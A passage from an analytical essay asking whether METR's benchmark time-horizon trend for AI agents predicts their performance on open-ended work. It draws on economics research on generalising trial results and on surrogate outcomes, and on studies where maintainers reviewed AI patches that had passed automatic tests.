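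The firm would still need a sound comparison. In Allcott's data, randomised results from other sites predicted the effect at a site better than a before-and-after comparison at that site did. Similarly, a benchmark from elsewhere may be a better guide than a firm's own records if those records don't separate what agents can do from which tasks staff chose to give them.

### How well one result predicts another

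Opower's letters were nearly identical everywhere, but most programmes vary from place to place. In *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, Vivalt (2020) examined how well the results of one study of an aid programme predict those of the next. According to *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design, the data came from 635 papers on 20 types of programme. A typical study correctly predicted the direction of a similar study's result 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Its prediction of the effect's size was likely to be off by about 249% of the effect itself.

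Both figures depend on how large the average effect is, so they are weaker evidence against carrying over results than they look. Suppose a programme raises test scores by one point on average, and its true effect varies between sites with a standard deviation of two points. If the effects are normally distributed, the programme raises scores at 69% of sites, and the typical deviation is 200% of the average. If the average effect were five points with the same variation, the programme would raise scores at 99% of sites, and the deviation would be 40% of the average. The first programme looks far less predictable, even though the effect varies by the same number of points in both cases.

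Vivalt (2019), presenting a draft of the paper, reported that studies predicted the direction of an effect correctly at least 90% of the time for only a few combinations of programme and outcome, such as bed nets and malaria, or school enrolment and cash grants that families receive only if they meet certain conditions. For most outcomes of microfinance (small loans and similar services for poor households), the figure was only slightly above 50%.

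Meager (2019), in *Understanding the Average Impact of Microcredit Expansions*, analysed household data from seven randomised trials of small loans in countries as different as Bosnia, India and Mexico. The lenders charged between 12% and 100% interest a year. The average effects on outcomes such as business profit and household consumption were around 5% of the control group's level, and could be close to zero. The effects differed less between countries than the published estimates did, because about 60% of the variation in those estimates was sampling noise.

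To separate noise from real differences, Meager used a model with two layers:

$$\hat{\tau}_k \sim N(\tau_k, se_k^2), \qquad \tau_k \sim N(\tau, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\tau_k$ is the true effect at site $k$, $\hat{\tau}_k$ is the trial's estimate of it, and $se_k$ is the standard error of that estimate. The true effects vary around an average $\tau$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ were zero, one large trial would be enough for all sites, but the larger $\sigma$ is, the less a trial at one site helps predict the effect at another. In the Opower data, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points and an average standard error of 0.18. Noise therefore accounts for very roughly $0.18^2/0.45^2$, or 16%, of the variation, and most of the differences between sites were real.

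The same correction applies to comparisons of agents on different kinds of work. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, corresponds to a standard error of about 0.9 doublings if we treat it as symmetrical on a log scale. Two independent measurements this imprecise would often differ by a factor of 2.5 even if the true horizons were equal.

The model also combines a noisy new measurement with earlier evidence. Suppose horizons on open-ended work average a quarter of benchmark horizons, a gap of two doublings, and the true gap varies between kinds of work with a standard deviation of one doubling. A small new study of legal work finds a gap of five doublings, with a standard error of one. The two sources are equally precise, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 3.5 doublings. The horizon on legal work would be about an eleventh of the benchmark horizon, rather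 than the 1/32 that the study found.

These numbers are made up, because nobody has measured horizons on enough kinds of open-ended work to estimate $\sigma$, which could be large. In the microcredit trials, loans had almost no effect on the profits of households that had never run a business, but the effects were larger and varied more between sites for households with business experience. Horizons could differ in a similar way between kinds of open-ended work, and a single average wouldn't show it.

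### Which differences between settings matter

In *From Local to Global*, Dehejia, Pop-Eleches and Samii (2019) used 142 census samples from 61 countries, enough to measure how prediction error grows as settings become less alike. They studied whether parents whose first two children are the same sex are more likely to have a third. Chance mostly determines a child's sex, so every census contains a natural experiment. On average, having two children of the same sex raised the chance of a third by about four percentage points.

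They then used each census to predict the result in every other one. When two settings had similar levels of education or income, the average error was close to zero. A difference of one standard deviation in one of these characteristics typically added five to ten percentage points of error, which is more than the average effect. But geographical distance had no clear relationship with the error up to about 10,000 kilometres. In a forum discussion, *Do Prof Eva Vivalt’s results show ‘evidence-based’ development isn’t all it’s cut out to be?*, Vivalt likewise reports little or no effect of geography in the data on aid programmes.

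The field of work may be a poor measure of how different two tasks are for AI agents, just as kilometres were a poor measure of how different two places were for fertility. Checking a contract against a list of required clauses could be closer to a software benchmark task than deciding how to restructure a large program, even though it is legal work. A forecaster needs to compare features of the tasks, such as how precise the goal is and how soon mistakes show.

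Features of the setting mattered more than features of individuals. Dehejia and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by adjusting first for each woman's age and education, and then for country-level variables such as income per head and the share of women in work. The country-level variables helped much more, and the individual characteristics did not seem to help at all when the outcome was whether the mother had a job. Allcott's utilities showed a similar pattern. Studies of agents tend to record features of each task, and these results suggest they should also record features of the workplace, including who answers the agent's questions and how current the documentation is.

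Choosing the single most similar census gave better predictions than averaging all the earlier ones. But the researchers could judge similarity well only because they had many earlier results to learn which characteristics mattered. Their errors became reasonably small from 1985, when they had 54 samples, but still ranged from about −3 to +2 percentage points on an effect of four points. AI forecasters have far fewer than 54 kinds of open-ended work measured on one scale.

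Dehejia and colleagues also worked out where a new experiment would be most useful. If researchers can study only one place, they should choose a typical one. If they already have many results and want to know how effects vary, they should choose the place least like those they have studied. METR already has hundreds of technical tasks with automatic checks, so by this reasoning another set of programming tasks would add less than a modest set from a field such as management or scientific planning.

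### When someone else runs the programme

A programme can also change when a different organisation delivers it. A scheme in Kenya hired extra teachers on short-term contracts, which makes classes smaller and gives teachers a stronger incentive to perform. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning* describes a randomised evaluation in 192 government primary schools in 2010 and 2011, in which a charity ran one version of the scheme and the government ran the other. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, in *Scaling Up What Works*, found that the charity's version raised test scores across diverse contexts, while the government's had no effect. They attribute the difference to practical constraints on delivery and to political forces that the programme set off as it grew.

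The Kenyan result is more informative than a comparison of two separate studies, because both versions were part of one trial. It also fits Vivalt's broader finding that government-run aid programmes had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after allowing for sample size.

A benchmark's tidy set-up resembles the charity's delivery. METR gives the agent written instructions and working tools, and no one changes the goal halfway through. At a firm, the same agent might start without access to a database, follow a guide that went out of date last year, and receive two conflicting requests. If it fails there at a task it could do on the benchmark, the second of the four assumptions, that an agent succeeds equally often on tasks with the same features, doesn't hold. To test this much as the Kenyan researchers did, a firm could give an agent the same tasks twice, once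 in an environment that evaluators had prepared and once in the environment its staff use.

Delivery does not always explain why small trials and large programmes get different results. Government "nudge units" test small changes, such as simpler letters or reminders, that encourage people to use a service or meet a deadline. According to *Generalisability*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared 126 trials by two such units in the United States with trials published in academic journals. On average, the academic nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points and the units' nudges raised it by 1.4.

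The average effect was about five sixths smaller when governments ran the nudges, but DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. A small trial often gives a large result by luck, and journals are more likely to publish it when it does. Seventy per cent of the 7.3-point difference is about 5.1 points, so without selective publication the academic average would have been about 3.6 points. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, such as their topic and how they were meant to influence people.

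Scaling up can also succeed after early failures. The Indian education charity Pratham developed Teaching at the Right Level, in which teachers group children by what they can already do instead of by age or grade. *From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2017) describes the charity's attempts to bring this method into government schools. Training government teachers and giving them materials was not enough to raise learning, but two later versions worked. In one, schools set aside a fixed period for the grouped lessons and supervisors supported the teachers. In the other, Pratham's own staff ran short, intensive camps inside the schools.

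Both versions kept the conditions under which the method had worked. Firms could do something similar for agents by writing clearer instructions, adding automatic tests or having a colleague answer questions. A first failure at a firm is therefore weak evidence about what agents could do there after a year of adjustment. But part of the improvement would come from the firm's effort, and no one could forecast that effort from the benchmark alone.

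### Why effects shrink, and which causes apply to agents

The economists Omar Al-Ubaydli, John List and Dana Suskind have studied why promising results often shrink when governments or companies expand a programme. They name four causes, some of which apply to AI agents better than others do: false positives, unrepresentative people or situations, spillovers between participants, and costs that rise with scale.

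Many of the academic nudge results were probably false positives, meaning they were mostly luck. METR's trend is too large for that explanation, since a rise from two seconds to 27 hours is more than 15 doublings, far beyond measurement error. Luck could still inflate the longest measured horizons. If four models had the same true horizon and each measurement had an independent error of about 0.9 doublings, the longest of the four measured horizons would be nearly twice the true one on average. The real inflation is probably smaller, because models attempt the same tasks and so share some of the error. If the inflation stayed constant, it would not affect the doubling time. Selective publication is a bigger worry for demonstrations, because a company can announce one impressive research result from an agent without saying how many other attempts failed, much as a journal can print only the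 striking trials.

Unrepresentative people in a trial correspond to unrepresentative tasks in a benchmark, so this cause of disappointing results applies well to AI. Unrepresentative situations also apply well, and medicine has a clear example. Allcott describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck. Only hospitals and surgeons with experience of the operation and low death rates could take part. The trials went well and use of the operation nearly doubled, but death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials, and drugs might have been better for some patients. Similarly, a company that copies the agent from a benchmark without the evaluators' preparation could get worse results than the benchmark showed.

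Spillovers are effects on people other than the one who receives the programme. Meager notes that a loan to one household can affect its neighbours, because they lend to each other informally and share a local economy. These effects grow as a programme reaches more people, so a small trial can miss them. For agents, spillovers mostly affect the value of the work. An agent's chance of fixing a bug doesn't depend on how many other firms use agents, although the price a client will pay for the fix might. But spillovers can sometimes make the work itself harder. For example, when many agents edit the same code, one agent's untidy changes can complicate the next one's task, which would lower success rates at work without changing the benchmark horizon.

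Rising costs apply mainly to checking. A program can score another thousand attempts for very little money, but an expert has to read the results of open-ended work. At half an hour each, judging 10,000 results takes 5,000 hours, and good reviewers may become harder to find as the volume grows. This limits how much open-ended work a firm can usefully hand over, so a forecast of which jobs agents will take on needs to include the cost of review. A forecast of their time horizon doesn't need to, because that cost has little to do with how long a task an agent can complete.

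### Where the comparison with agents fails

None of these studies tests whether a trend holds in a new setting. They test whether a programme's effect on people, usually measured over one period, holds there, whereas a time-horizon forecast applies a growth rate across successive AI systems to a new kind of work. Economists could study something similar if a charity improved its teaching method every year and tested each version in both its own classes and government schools, to see whether the gap between the two sets of results stayed the same. Teaching at the Right Level went through several versions, but researchers tested them in different places and under different arrangements, so the results do not form such a series.

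Allcott found that savings were about 0.17 percentage points smaller at sites that started a year later. The letters were going to different customers and, as far as anyone knows, were not getting worse. Controlling for the utilities' recorded characteristics removed just under a third of this decline.

Selection could distort the growth of time horizons in a similar way if it became stronger as tasks got longer. An hour's work that a program can score is fairly easy to find, but month-long projects with a complete automatic check are probably atypical of projects that long. Suppose, for illustration, that the horizon on ordinary work was half the benchmark horizon when the benchmark horizon was one hour, but only an eighth of it at 40 hours. The horizon on ordinary work would then double every 5.8 months instead of every 3.6.

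The economists could also measure outcomes consistently, so their errors may be smaller than those in forecasts of open-ended work. An electricity meter measures the same thing at every site, and a census counts children in much the same way in every country. Because the later sites had meters, Allcott could discover that the predictions were too high. Research and management have no equivalent measure, so a forecasting error could go unnoticed for years, and part of any measured gap could come from a change in what the score means. The trial studies mostly kept the same outcome measure, and they show that predictions can fail even then.

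The most hopeful difference is that developers can redesign an agent. Opower sent much the same letter to its hundredth site as to its first, but a developer that learns its agents handle vague instructions badly can train the next model on them. Firms can rearrange their work in the meantime. However, developers may put most of their effort into tasks that are easy to score, which would widen the gap between those tasks and open-ended work. The gap for next year's models may therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured with this year's.

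## Whether the trend holds across kinds of checkable task

METR can test part of the forecast on its own benchmark, because some of the tasks resemble real work more than others. If agents improved more slowly on the more realistic tasks, the gap between their performance on the benchmark and in the workplace would probably be widening. Other benchmarks extend the test to fields such as mathematics, science and driving.

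### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that tend to make real tasks harder than benchmark tasks, such as limited resources, irreversible mistakes, surroundings that change while the agent works, and scoring rules that the instructions don't fully explain. Two contractors and a researcher marked which features applied to each task that takes a person a minute or longer. A task's messiness score is the number of features that apply to it. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. By comparison, writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

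Agents did worse on messier tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each extra messy feature went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower. If an agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks with two of these features, we would expect it to succeed on about 38% of those with six. This is evidence about the level of ability. Messiness accounted for only a quarter of the differences that length left unexplained, so tasks of equal length and messiness can still differ a lot in difficulty.

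To compare rates of improvement, the researchers split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is METR's most direct evidence that the trend carries over to messier tasks, even though the level of success doesn't.

Equal gains in percentage points need not mean equal doubling times, though. On a METR logistic curve of typical steepness, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 5% to 45% takes about 4.6 doublings of the horizon, while raising it from 30% to 70% takes about 2.8. Success rates were lower in the messier half of the tasks, so horizons may even have grown faster there.

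The researchers chose the features partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time. They warn that this could exaggerate the effect of messiness, and that adjusting for it may work less well for much later models. People and agents can also find different things messy. In one experiment, the researchers changed a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, giving the files meaningless names and making the prompt vaguer. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. The original prompt mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, although the file was named "ARA report". With the vaguer prompt, it searched more widely.

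### Which result should have been the headline

In *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, Witkin argues that METR publicised the wrong result. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of the tasks, and Witkin sees a strong case for making that the headline because METR itself regards those tasks as closer to real work.

The 30% figure is a good reason for caution about how well models perform on messy tasks, but messiness only partly explains it, because METR's messier tasks also tend to be longer. Success rates on messier tasks under an hour rose by 40 points, so they must have ended above 30%. The figure also covers only models from one period, so it doesn't measure the rate of improvement.

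METR did not comment on Witkin's article before publication. In a January 2026 post that answers various criticisms without mentioning Witkin's, METR (2026) says the most important numbers are the slope of the long-run trend and the date when it reaches a horizon of one working month, and that the exact horizon of any particular model matters less.

Witkin objects that this defence works only if METR's task lengths are all wrong by the same factor. Many of the people METR timed were experienced engineers working outside their speciality. If specialists' speed advantage over them grows with task length, horizons measured in specialists' time would double more slowly, as they might when measured in insiders' time.

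The error in METR's task times would have to be very large to overturn the long-run trend. The task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. Suppose METR's times are right for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, with the error growing steadily in between. In specialists' time, the tasks would span a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings, and a seven-month doubling time would become 8.5 months. An error of the same size would affect the recent trend more because that trend covers fewer doublings. If the fivefold error built up over only six doublings, the true doubling time would be about 1.6 times the measured one. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no human timings and that a systematic mistake in estimating them could distort estimates of how much progress sped up in 2025.

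Uneven errors of this kind occur in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software. Its estimates are of how long each repair would take an engineer who knows the code. METR timed its own workers on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, and they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The estimates for longer repairs were closer to the workers' times. Underestimating only the easy tasks makes weak models' horizons too short, which makes later progress look faster. Kwa and colleagues give this as a possible reason why the doubling time was about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

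Random timing errors matter less for the trend. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), about 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. Correcting for this noise might shorten the newest models' horizons by around 30%, although METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, which is small compared with the roughly 14 doublings between GPT-2's horizon of two seconds and Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours. In ErnestScribbler's outside check, horizons also changed much more than doubling times did.

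Witkin also estimates that almost two thirds of the tasks in the largest part of METR's 2025 suite carry some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training. METR recalculated horizons without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most changed by 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at the kind of optimisation problem they contain. However, dropping public tasks does not correct for developers training models on similar tasks.

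### Whether every doubling means the same

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length adds the same amount of difficulty for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI models. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard a question is from who gets it wrong. They then fitted a spline, a flexible curve, relating a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes a person.

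The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI on average. A model therefore needs only a small gain in ability to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but a much larger gain to go from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. The correction mostly changes the horizons of GPT-4-era models, which fell in the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth.

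The flat stretch matters for open-ended work because the relationship between length and difficulty may be different there. Suppose one underlying ability determines success on both kinds of work, but each doubling of length adds one and a half times as much difficulty on open-ended tasks. A gain in ability that doubles the benchmark horizon then produces only two thirds of a doubling on open-ended work. If the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the open-ended horizon doubles every 5.4 months. The gap between the two horizons would widen even though agents were improving at both kinds of work.

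METR's tasks also stop at about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian point out that the trend could flatten or steepen again on longer tasks. Extrapolating the benchmark trend is uncertain even before applying it to other kinds of work. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts.

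The shape of the success curve fitted to a single model mostly affects the level of its estimated time horizon, sometimes in odd ways. METR found that treating Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the fitted curve became steeper when it no longer had to account for a few failures on easy tasks. Other reasonable curves shortened recent models' horizons by up to 35%. METR considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, since it often shifts a horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

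### Other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine benchmarks from published scores instead of new experiments. Where only an overall score was available, it assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as is typical in METR's own suite, then calculated the horizon that would produce that score. Software was not an outlier, since the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more across science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and those horizons doubled every two to six months.

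In tasks that require operating websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, so the trend seems to have carried over well even though the level did not. At one doubling every four months, the gap equals 21 to 27 months of growth, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. However, the data are limited, and inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures on one of the two benchmarks. Developers can work directly on a weakness that specific, but the causes of failure in open-ended work may be harder to isolate.

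Self-driving was the exception. METR estimated that the time horizon of Tesla's driving system doubled about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows 2.3-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold. Tesla's system differs greatly from a language-model agent, and METR had to use a separate method to measure it. But its data were also METR's only series from real-world use instead of a benchmark, so the comparison includes no real-world case in which progress kept up with the benchmarks.

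In some fields a time horizon makes little sense. On one test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of half an hour to an hour. Extrapolating from those scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes of video, which is a poor guide to how long a task the model can do. METR also notes that on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 would succeed. The same could be true of some open-ended work. If a ten-minute reply to an angry client were harder for an agent than a ten-hour summary of case files, the agent would have no meaningful horizon on such work to extrapolate.

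In a comment on Transformer, Witkin argues that the agreement between the other benchmarks adds little evidence, because they share the same sources of error. Many of the human times were estimated, not measured. For one mathematics contest, for instance, METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. The tasks are also similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models for all of these benchmarks. *WeirdML time horizons* reports a doubling time of 4.8 months on unusual machine-learning problems, but it used language models to estimate the human times.

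Shared errors in human times would mainly affect the level of the time horizons. Training is a greater concern for the trend, because it could speed up progress on every benchmark at once without speeding up progress on other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify as it has in programming and mathematics. METR adds that researchers may create benchmarks mostly in fields where they expect progress soon, so a survey of benchmarks would miss the slow fields. This resembles the site selection in Opower's trials. METR also expects benchmark tasks to be easier for AI than real tasks in the same field, but it does not know whether the gap is a constant factor or whether AI improves at different rates on the two.

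### Why some long tasks are easy

Horizons can also differ widely within software. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and the research group Epoch AI, an agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The new program's output must match the original's exactly, including on tests the agent never sees. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours, for $251. The benchmark's creators believe the same job would take an engineer without AI two to 17 weeks. The best rebuilt versions passed all but one of 2,001 tests.

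At 40 hours a week, two to 17 weeks is 80 to 680 hours, far more than the 12 hours METR had measured on its usual tasks for the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6. One success doesn't establish a 50% horizon, and The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 scored 56% overall and that every model failed on the most complex programs. But Cotra also judged that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on certain extremely well-specified software tasks. So even among software tasks that a program can score, horizons seem to differ by a factor of eight or more.

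METR has suggested two explanations for the strong results on MirrorCode. The tasks give the agent a precise specification to check its work against, and AI companies may already train models on similar tasks. Memorisation could also contribute, since the models have probably seen the original code. However, Epoch AI doubts that it explains most of the results, because agents rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others they showed signs of having memorised.

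METR's two explanations lead to different forecasts. If precise specifications make tasks easier, agents should have much shorter horizons on vaguely specified work, but those horizons could still double at the same rate. If training on similar tasks is the main explanation, horizons will grow fastest where companies can produce such tasks cheaply, and the gap with open-ended work could widen. MirrorCode's results so far can't distinguish between the explanations.

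An analysis from June 2026 examined which features make tasks in METR's usual suite easy or hard for agents. Its author had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 explore each task's working environment and rate the task on about 25 factors. Several concerned checkability, such as whether an agent could check its exact score easily and any number of times. The author then compared these ratings with how far four recent models' success rates were above or below those predicted from their time horizons.

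Checkability had no clear relationship with difficulty. The author chose three factors in advance as the most promising, and at least two of them combined easy checking with other conditions. Their effects were small, and one was the opposite of what the author expected. The only factor in a wider set with a significant effect was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew, and that effect was barely significant and appeared on only one of three measures.

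This is weak evidence that checkability doesn't matter. The margins of error were wide, and the author attributes the lack of a result mostly to limits of the method and data. The tasks also differed in whether the agent could see how it was doing along the way, but a program scored all of them, so the result provides little evidence about work that no program can score.

Applying the transport formula requires a list of features that account for how hard tasks are, and nobody has found a good one even for METR's own suite. Such features probably exist, because models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models' results after allowing for task length.

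### The limits of messier benchmarks

These comparisons make it more likely that a trend measured on one kind of scorable task holds on another, at least among tasks done with text and code. They can't establish whether it holds for open-ended work. One of METR's 16 messiness features is scoring that isn't purely automatic, but code determines the final score on every task in the suite, so this feature can't show the effect of having a person decide the score.

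Extrapolating from the other features doesn't solve this. A research paper with a messiness of 12 has about nine more of the features than METR's average task. If each one lowered the success rate by eight percentage points, an agent that succeeds on 60% of average tasks would have a success rate below zero on papers that take the same amount of time. The effect must level off somewhere, but METR has no tasks with a messiness above 8, so we can't tell where. Agents improved equally on the messier and tidier halves of the suite, but that result has the same limit, because even the messier half is much tidier than a research paper.

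METR could write messier tasks that a program can still score, but AI companies can train on any such task. METR observes that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, it would in effect have to build more realistic training tasks than the companies do, which is hard. Asking experts to grade work that has already passed an automatic check avoids part of this difficulty, because the experts can reject work for faults the check doesn't test for.

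## Work graded twice, by automatic tests and by people

When a person reviews work that a program has already scored, both grades apply to the same agent's attempt at the same task, so any difference between them must come from different criteria for success. Grading twice therefore isolates the third of the four assumptions, that the score means the same thing on the benchmark and at work. An automatic check is a surrogate outcome, and medical statisticians have long studied when such an outcome can stand in for the one that matters.

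### When a surrogate can be trusted

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a criterion for a valid surrogate. Its central condition is that once we know a patient's surrogate result, learning which treatment the patient received tells us nothing more about the true outcome:

$$P(Y \mid S, X) = P(Y \mid S)$$

Here $X$ is the treatment, $S$ the surrogate and $Y$ the outcome that matters. For agents, let $X$ be the AI model, $S$ whether its work passes the tests, and $Y$ whether an expert would accept the work. The condition then requires that an expert be equally likely to accept passing work from any model, though the expert may still reject some of it.

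If the condition fails, a treatment can improve the surrogate but worsen the true outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. After a heart attack, people with irregular heartbeats die more often, so doctors used to prescribe drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which reported its first results in 1989, patients on two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

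The same can happen with test scores. Suppose work that fails the tests is never acceptable, and a new model raises the pass rate from 50% to 80%.

| Model | Pass rate | Acceptable share of passes | Acceptable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| New model, same share | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| New model, lower share | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| New model, much lower share | 80% | 35% | 28% |

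In the third row, the score rises by 30 points but acceptable output rises by only 10. In the last row, the score rises and acceptable output falls. The break-even share is 37.5%, because 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30, which matches the old model's acceptable output of 30%.

These shares have a large effect on time horizons. If the pass rate follows a logistic curve with a steepness of 0.7, and 60% of passing attempts are acceptable at every task length, then half of all attempts are acceptable where the pass rate is 83%. That happens at a tenth of the benchmark horizon. As long as the share stays at 60%, the two horizons double at the same rate, so the trend carries over even though the horizon for acceptable work is shorter. If the share falls to 55%, the horizon for acceptable work drops from a tenth to about 1/27 of the benchmark horizon. This drop cancels about 1.4 doublings, or five months of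 progress at the current rate. Below 50%, the agent has no 50% horizon for acceptable work, however long its benchmark horizon is.

One surrogate is often too crude, so the economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several into a surrogate index. Researchers first fit a model that predicts long-term outcomes from short-term ones, using a dataset that contains both. They then apply the model to everyone in an experiment and compare the predictions for the treated and control groups. In a Californian job-training trial, employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment over nine years.

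The method assumes that treatment in the experiment is as good as random, that the short-term measures together meet Prentice's condition, and that they predict the long-term outcome equally well in both datasets. A software firm could build an index from test results, style warnings and the length of each change to predict which changes its reviewers will accept. But it would probably have to fit the index to past changes written by people. Agents may make mistakes that people seldom make, so reviewers might accept an agent's change less often than a person's change with the same index.

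### Eighteen issues from two projects

METR (2025) tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two open-source software projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what goes into it, between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Each came with tests, hidden from the agent, that the human author had written for their own solution.

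The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, plus or minus 19 percentage points. METR researchers then reviewed one run for each of 15 issues and judged that none of the 15 had produced code the project could merge (add to the project) without substantial further work.

Only four of those 15 runs had passed the tests, so the zero is less striking than it sounds. Even if half of all passing code were ready to merge, four rejections in a row would happen about one time in 16. The pattern of faults is more informative:

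| Fault | Among 4 runs that passed the tests | Among 11 runs that failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 4 | 10 |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 3 | 8 of 9 |
| Formatting or typing errors | 3 | 8 |
| Other problems with code quality | 2 | 7 |

Passing runs had these faults about as often as failing ones, except for faults in core functionality. In this small sample, then, METR could learn little from the tests about the rest of the work. For one issue, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji in two. Its version passed 26 thorough tests and did the same job as the human's, but it was wordier, didn't use a suitable function the project already had, and lacked adequate tests and documentation.

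Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, which roughly predicts its 38% pass rate on issues averaging 1.3 hours. The benchmark level therefore carried over quite well to the core of the work, and the shortfall came from the stricter standard of success. But both projects are large and mature, with strict rules on documentation and testing, and METR thinks agents might do better in projects with looser rules. Results from a single model also can't show whether the gap is growing.

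### Maintainers review code that passed

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to public software. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches, or proposed code changes, for 95 issues. The patches came from five models dating from mid-2024 to September 2025, and all but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests.

METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, without telling the maintainers which ones were human. The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

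After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that passed. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

The adjustment may be too generous to the agents because it allows for maintainers rejecting good patches but not for their accepting bad ones. If they also accepted a tenth of the bad patches, a model with 34% acceptance would produce good work 41% of the time instead of 50%, since (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.68 − 0.10) ≈ 0.41. On the other hand, the human patches had an advantage that no adjustment removes, because developers usually revise a patch after comments before a project merges it, while the agents had one attempt.

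Tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests attached to open-source changes to check one particular solution, so the tests can be too strict. When METR's maintainers reviewed a few patches that had failed the tests, they found valid ones for only one issue in 27. METR did not choose those patches at random, but such errors would have to be far more common to close the 24-point gap.

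The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches that had passed the automatic tests: the code was of poor quality (for example, it ignored the project's style), it broke other parts of the program, or it did not fix the original problem. The mix of reasons varied by model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality, and the acceptance rate hardly rose. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

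The results also conflict with Prentice's condition, because two models with nearly the same test score can differ in how much acceptable work they produce. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 61 and 63 issues, respectively, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker.

METR converted both sets of verdicts into time horizons:

| Model | 50% horizon by tests | 50% horizon by maintainers |
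|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The tests overstate Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon about sevenfold. METR is confident that the overstatement is large, though the individual figures are rough because SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of lengths.

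### Whether the gap is growing

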